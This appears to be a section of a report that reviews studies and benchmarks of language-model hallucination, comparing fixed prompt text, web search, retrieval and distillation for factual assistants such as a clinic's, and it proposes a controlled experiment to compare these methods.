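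Kamal and colleagues then compared three systems on 50 more questions. They scored the answers with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled student, no retrieval | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Undistilled model with retrieval | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| Distilled student with retrieval | 0.472 | 0.568 |

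They conclude that distillation teaches the student how to analyse a provision, while retrieval determines which provision it analyses. This is plausible and would suit a field where rules change more often than the way lawyers reason. But the scores are weak evidence that the combined system gives more truthful answers.

ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest series of words it shares with the reference in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has k words, the answer has m and the reference has n, the score is usually 2k/(m + n). Suppose the reference is "The tenant must give thirty days' notice". The false answer "The tenant must give sixty days' notice" shares six of seven words and scores 0.86. The true answer "Thirty days' notice is required from the tenant" scores only 0.40, because its words come in a different order.

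Another problem is that the teacher, not a lawyer, wrote the reference answers, using retrieved passages. Kamal and colleagues had trained the student to imitate that teacher, so a high score mainly shows that the student resembles it. If the teacher misread a statute, a student that copied the mistake would score higher than one that got the law right. The undistilled model may have lost points simply for writing in its own style.

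Earlier attempts in the study suggest the same. Two students trained by ordinary fine-tuning scored only about 0.20 with retrieval, which Kamal and colleagues attribute to the training method. However, those students learned from two larger models, not from the teacher that supplied the reference answers. The score rose to 0.39 in the first version trained on that teacher's answers and probabilities, so some of the gain may have come from the change of teacher. Answer length probably mattered too. The distilled student averaged 411 tokens without retrieval, about twice as many as with it, and a longer answer increases m and lowers the score.

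Other measures of the combined system gave conflicting results. An automated judge rated its answers' faithfulness to the law from 1 to 5 and gave 35 of the 50 the lowest rating. Fifteen of those 35 had a ROUGE-L score above 0.50. Kamal and colleagues take this as proof that the judge was unreliable, but an answer can share the teacher's wording and still be unfaithful. A practising lawyer rated 45 of the answers 4 or 5 and none below 3, which is better evidence in the system's favour. The lawyer did not rate the other two systems, though, so these ratings cannot show that combining the methods helped.

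The study also did not test what happens when a law changes. The teacher's answers were based on the statutes in force at the time, so the student may have memorised some of those statutes along with the method. If parliament then amended an act, the new passage could conflict with the old law in the student's weights. The student may also fail to indicate when its passages lack an answer. Kamal and colleagues discarded teacher answers with phrases such as "does not provide", so the student was trained on few if any examples of such a reply. The phone version has only the statutes that shipped with the app, so it would need to give that reply when asked about a newer act.

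## What tests of current models show

Kamal and colleagues tested their phone assistant on only 50 questions. Public benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands and cover the commercial models that most people use, so they give a better idea of how often a model makes things up when it can search, when it has a document to read, and when it has only its weights.

### With and without web search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model was instructed to cite a source for every factual claim, and it answered either from its weights or with web search.

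Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if its cited source was wrong, did not exist or did not support it. The judge, GPT-5 mini, looked up the sources and read them in full where it could. In programming, it failed a whole reply if any package, function or argument in it did not exist. Two graduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

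To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects and all 200 from programming. The table gives the percentage of claims that counted as hallucinations, except in programming, where it gives the percentage of replies.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
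| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine questions. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude slightly worse on programming, but both differences could easily be chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on the same law questions ranged from 25.7% to 33.5%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it.

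The rates without search probably overstate how often the models' claims were false. A correct medical rule attributed to the wrong guideline counts as a hallucination by this definition, and citing a source from memory is harder than recalling the rule. On research questions, Claude's citations were wrong or invented for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 28.1% and 6.4%.

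With search, most of the remaining errors came from citing a real source for details it did not support. One model, for example, cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change. Even with search, GPT-5.2 made such unsupported claims in 51.6% of cases on research questions, and Claude did so in 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to open. This problem would not affect a clinic's price list, whether the clinic put it in the prompt or in an index.

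Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. Errors could be repeated in this way whether the assistant uses a fixed text or retrieval. For example, if the assistant wrongly tells a patient that a B12 injection costs £45, that reply becomes part of the prompt and contradicts the price list.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, models abstained more often about invented paintings and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to guess when its training data contained a few traces of the subject. If so, models may also guess about a small clinic that appears on only a handful of web pages.

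Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are now about a year old, so newer models may have lower rates. The results are good evidence that searching the web is better than providing no text. Fan and colleagues did not test a fixed text, which would also give the model information. For most of their questions, nobody could have known in advance what to put in it.

### Recall, search and supplied documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested recall, search and the use of a supplied document separately, along with a fourth ability that involves images. For recall, models answered 2,104 questions without looking anything up, and all the answers were in Wikipedia. For search, they answered 1,884 questions, all using the same search engine. In the third test, each model received a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that called for a long answer, and a system instruction to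 use only the information provided. This test is the closest of the three to putting fixed knowledge in a system prompt, but the document was different for each request.

Gemini models graded the recall and search answers against reference answers. For the document test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judged whether the prompt supported everything in the answer. An answer failed if it contained any unsupported claim or was too vague to be useful. The table gives December 2025 scores as percentages. Cheng and colleagues reported correct answers and abstentions. The "wrong" columns give the remainder, which may include a few answers the judge was unsure about.

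| Model | Recall, right | Recall, wrong | Search, right | Search, wrong | Document, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 74.8 | 17.9 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 mini answered about half as many recall questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.5, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers because it abstained on 67.6% of the questions. The better choice therefore depends on whether accuracy or avoiding false statements matters more to the user.

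Claude's rate of wrong answers was 55.5% in the recall test and 9.9% in the search test. The difference does not show how much search helped, because the tests used different questions, selected in different ways. To make the questions difficult, Cheng and colleagues removed any recall question that at least one of five open models could answer, and any search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

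A search question has one short answer, while a long answer about a document makes many claims and fails if any of them is unsupported. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes only 67% of the time. The lower scores in the document test therefore do not show that models handle a supplied text worse than search results.

The judges also made mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 320 answers, about 79% of which were fully supported. GPT-5 passed 73% of the supported answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83%. At these rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. This estimate is rough because the judges' pass rates may vary with the model being judged, but models scoring near 70% may make fewer unsupported claims than their scores suggest.

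The o3 model scored 36.2%, far below models with similar search scores, and judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap. It was good at finding facts but apparently often added things that the document did not contain. If the clinic chose a model by its search score, it could end up with one that adds details that aren't in the price list.

### How often a model guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions test recall, so the results concern what is in a model's weights and whether the model indicates when an answer is missing.

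Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate in an unusual way:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so it leaves out correct answers. Suppose one assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and declines one. Its hallucination rate is 90%. Another gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 33%, although it has given patients more than twice as many false answers. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often users receive false information.

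In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46 on a scale from −100 to 100. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the company's description suggests, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

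The most cautious models have improved a lot. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, and that the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. This lowers most models' net scores but should hardly affect the hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers.

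This rate roughly corresponds to h, the chance of a false answer when the prompt lacks the fact, in the clinic's earlier calculation about stale facts. That calculation set h at 50%. With its other values unchanged and a fresh text, the two methods produce equally many false answers when h is 12.5%. If h is 69%, the fixed text leads to false answers on about 7% of questions and retrieval on about 13%. If h is 4%, the figures are about 4% and 3%, so retrieval produces slightly fewer false answers, but it also leaves more questions unanswered.

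The choice of model could therefore matter more than the choice between a fixed text and retrieval. However, Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less when given some text, so a rate measured without text may be too optimistic for either method. The clinic would have to measure h on its own questions.

### Retrieval in legal questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight retrieval systems, each combining one of four models with either keyword or vector search. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

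The answers and the labels for each claim came from an earlier benchmark. An answer counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one of its claims. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers.

| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, vector | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
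| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

The better search method depended on the model. On both laws, GPT-5 hallucinated less with keyword search, while GPT-4 hallucinated less with vector search. Two studies that each compared a fixed text with a different search method could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Long answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim, because they make more claims than a short reply such as "13:00". GPT-5 with keyword search made an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one.

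Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which they describe as counting only claims that the evidence contradicts. This rate should never be higher than the ordinary rate, which also includes every contradicted claim. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%, and the strict rate is also higher in four other results. The two rates must come from different labels or comparisons, so 8.3% is not a reliable estimate of how often even the best system makes errors.

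A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, 71 on each law, to test six of the systems. Das and colleagues conclude that the main patterns held. GPT models still tended to hallucinate less than Llama, but GPT-5 with keyword search lost its lead. Its hallucination rate on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, while GPT-4 with vector search had the lowest rates on both laws, at 4.2% and 8.5%. The new set is too small to rank the systems precisely, but GPT-5's fourfold increase is a good reason not to trust a result from one set of questions.

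Some of the hardest questions contained a false assumption. One asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. Many systems accepted the assumption and explained the nonexistent rule. Similarly, a patient might ask how late the clinic stays open on Sundays when it is closed that day. A fixed text with the whole timetable would make the mistake easy to notice. A search might return only the weekday and Saturday hours, and the assistant might give one of those.

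The study did not test a fixed text. The GDPR fits in the context window of most current models, so the same models could have answered the same questions with the entire law in the prompt.

### A fair comparison

None of these tests fully separates the effect of searching from the effect of having the information. Fan and colleagues compared search with giving the model no text. Cheng and colleagues changed the questions along with the source of the facts. The Artificial Analysis questions test recall, and all eight legal systems used retrieval. Chan and colleagues gave one model the same documents both as fixed text and through retrieval, but asked only questions that the documents could answer. Do Rosario and colleagues included some questions that their documents could not answer, but tested only retrieval products.

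A fair experiment would extend the earlier proposal for comparing trained models, using one open model and the same facts and questions throughout. The table lists the versions needed for a clinic with 200 facts.

| Version | Training on the facts | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | None |
| Fixed | None | All 200 facts |
| Retrieved | None | The lines that a search returns |
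| Perfect search | None | The right line only |
| Fixed and trained | Sample conversations with all 200 facts in the system message | All 200 facts |
| Retrieved and trained | The same conversations with retrieved lines | The lines that a search returns |
| Distilled | Answers from a model that had the facts | None |
| Combined | None | The stable facts, plus retrieved lines for the rest |

The version with perfect search makes the others easier to interpret. If it answers 97% of questions correctly and the fixed version 95%, the other 199 lines lowered accuracy by two points. If the retrieved version scores 88%, imperfect search lowered accuracy by nine points. Researchers could then tell whether retrieval needs a better search or a better model. They should also test two kinds of search, since Das and colleagues found that the choice can make a large difference.

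A fact's position in the prompt could confound the results, because fixed facts normally go in the system message and retrieved ones come later. Researchers could test this by giving the model only the correct fact, in the system message in some trials and as a search result in others. If the model follows it equally often in both places, position does not explain any difference between the main versions.

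The test should use invented clinics, so that the model cannot already know their prices. One drawback is that models abstain more readily about things that don't exist, as Fan and colleagues found. Including a few real clinics, with their permission, would show whether an assistant guesses more when its training data contained some information about the clinic.

Most of the questions should be about facts that stay the same. After training, the researchers would change 40 of the 200 facts. For 20 of them, they would update the text and the index to test whether a trained model still gives the old answer. For the other 20, they would leave the old line in both places to test what happens when nobody maintains the text. Some questions would be about things the clinic never wrote down, such as its Christmas hours, and others would contain false assumptions. Every question should come in several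 wordings to check whether rewording changes the answer.

Researchers should score each answer separately for truth and consistency, since an assistant that repeats an outdated price is consistent but wrong. When testing retrieval, they should compare the answer with both the retrieved lines in the prompt and the whole collection, because when a search fails, the model may still guess an answer that matches a line it never received.

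They should also count abstentions separately and note the reason for each. The model is correct to decline to give the Christmas hours, but it fails if it declines to give the B12 price when the price is in the prompt. If the search missed the price, the model was right to decline, but the system failed because the patient still leaves without an answer.

A program could mark most answers, because nearly all of them are times, prices or names. This would avoid the kind of judging errors that affected the FACTS scores. People who don't know which version produced an answer could mark the rest and check a sample of the program's decisions.

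The experiment would need about 840 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the false-answer rates in the earlier calculation, 6.3% for the fixed text and about 10% for retrieval. This assumes that the two versions make their mistakes independently. One clinic has only 200 facts, and several questions about the same fact add much less information than questions about different facts. Ten invented clinics would provide 2,000 facts, but every trained version would then require training a separate model for each clinic.

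Researchers could then repeat the untrained versions with 2,000 and 20,000 facts per clinic, or about 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, to see how size affects each method. They should record cost and response time at each size with caching on, since a clinic might accept a slightly less accurate assistant if it were ten times cheaper.
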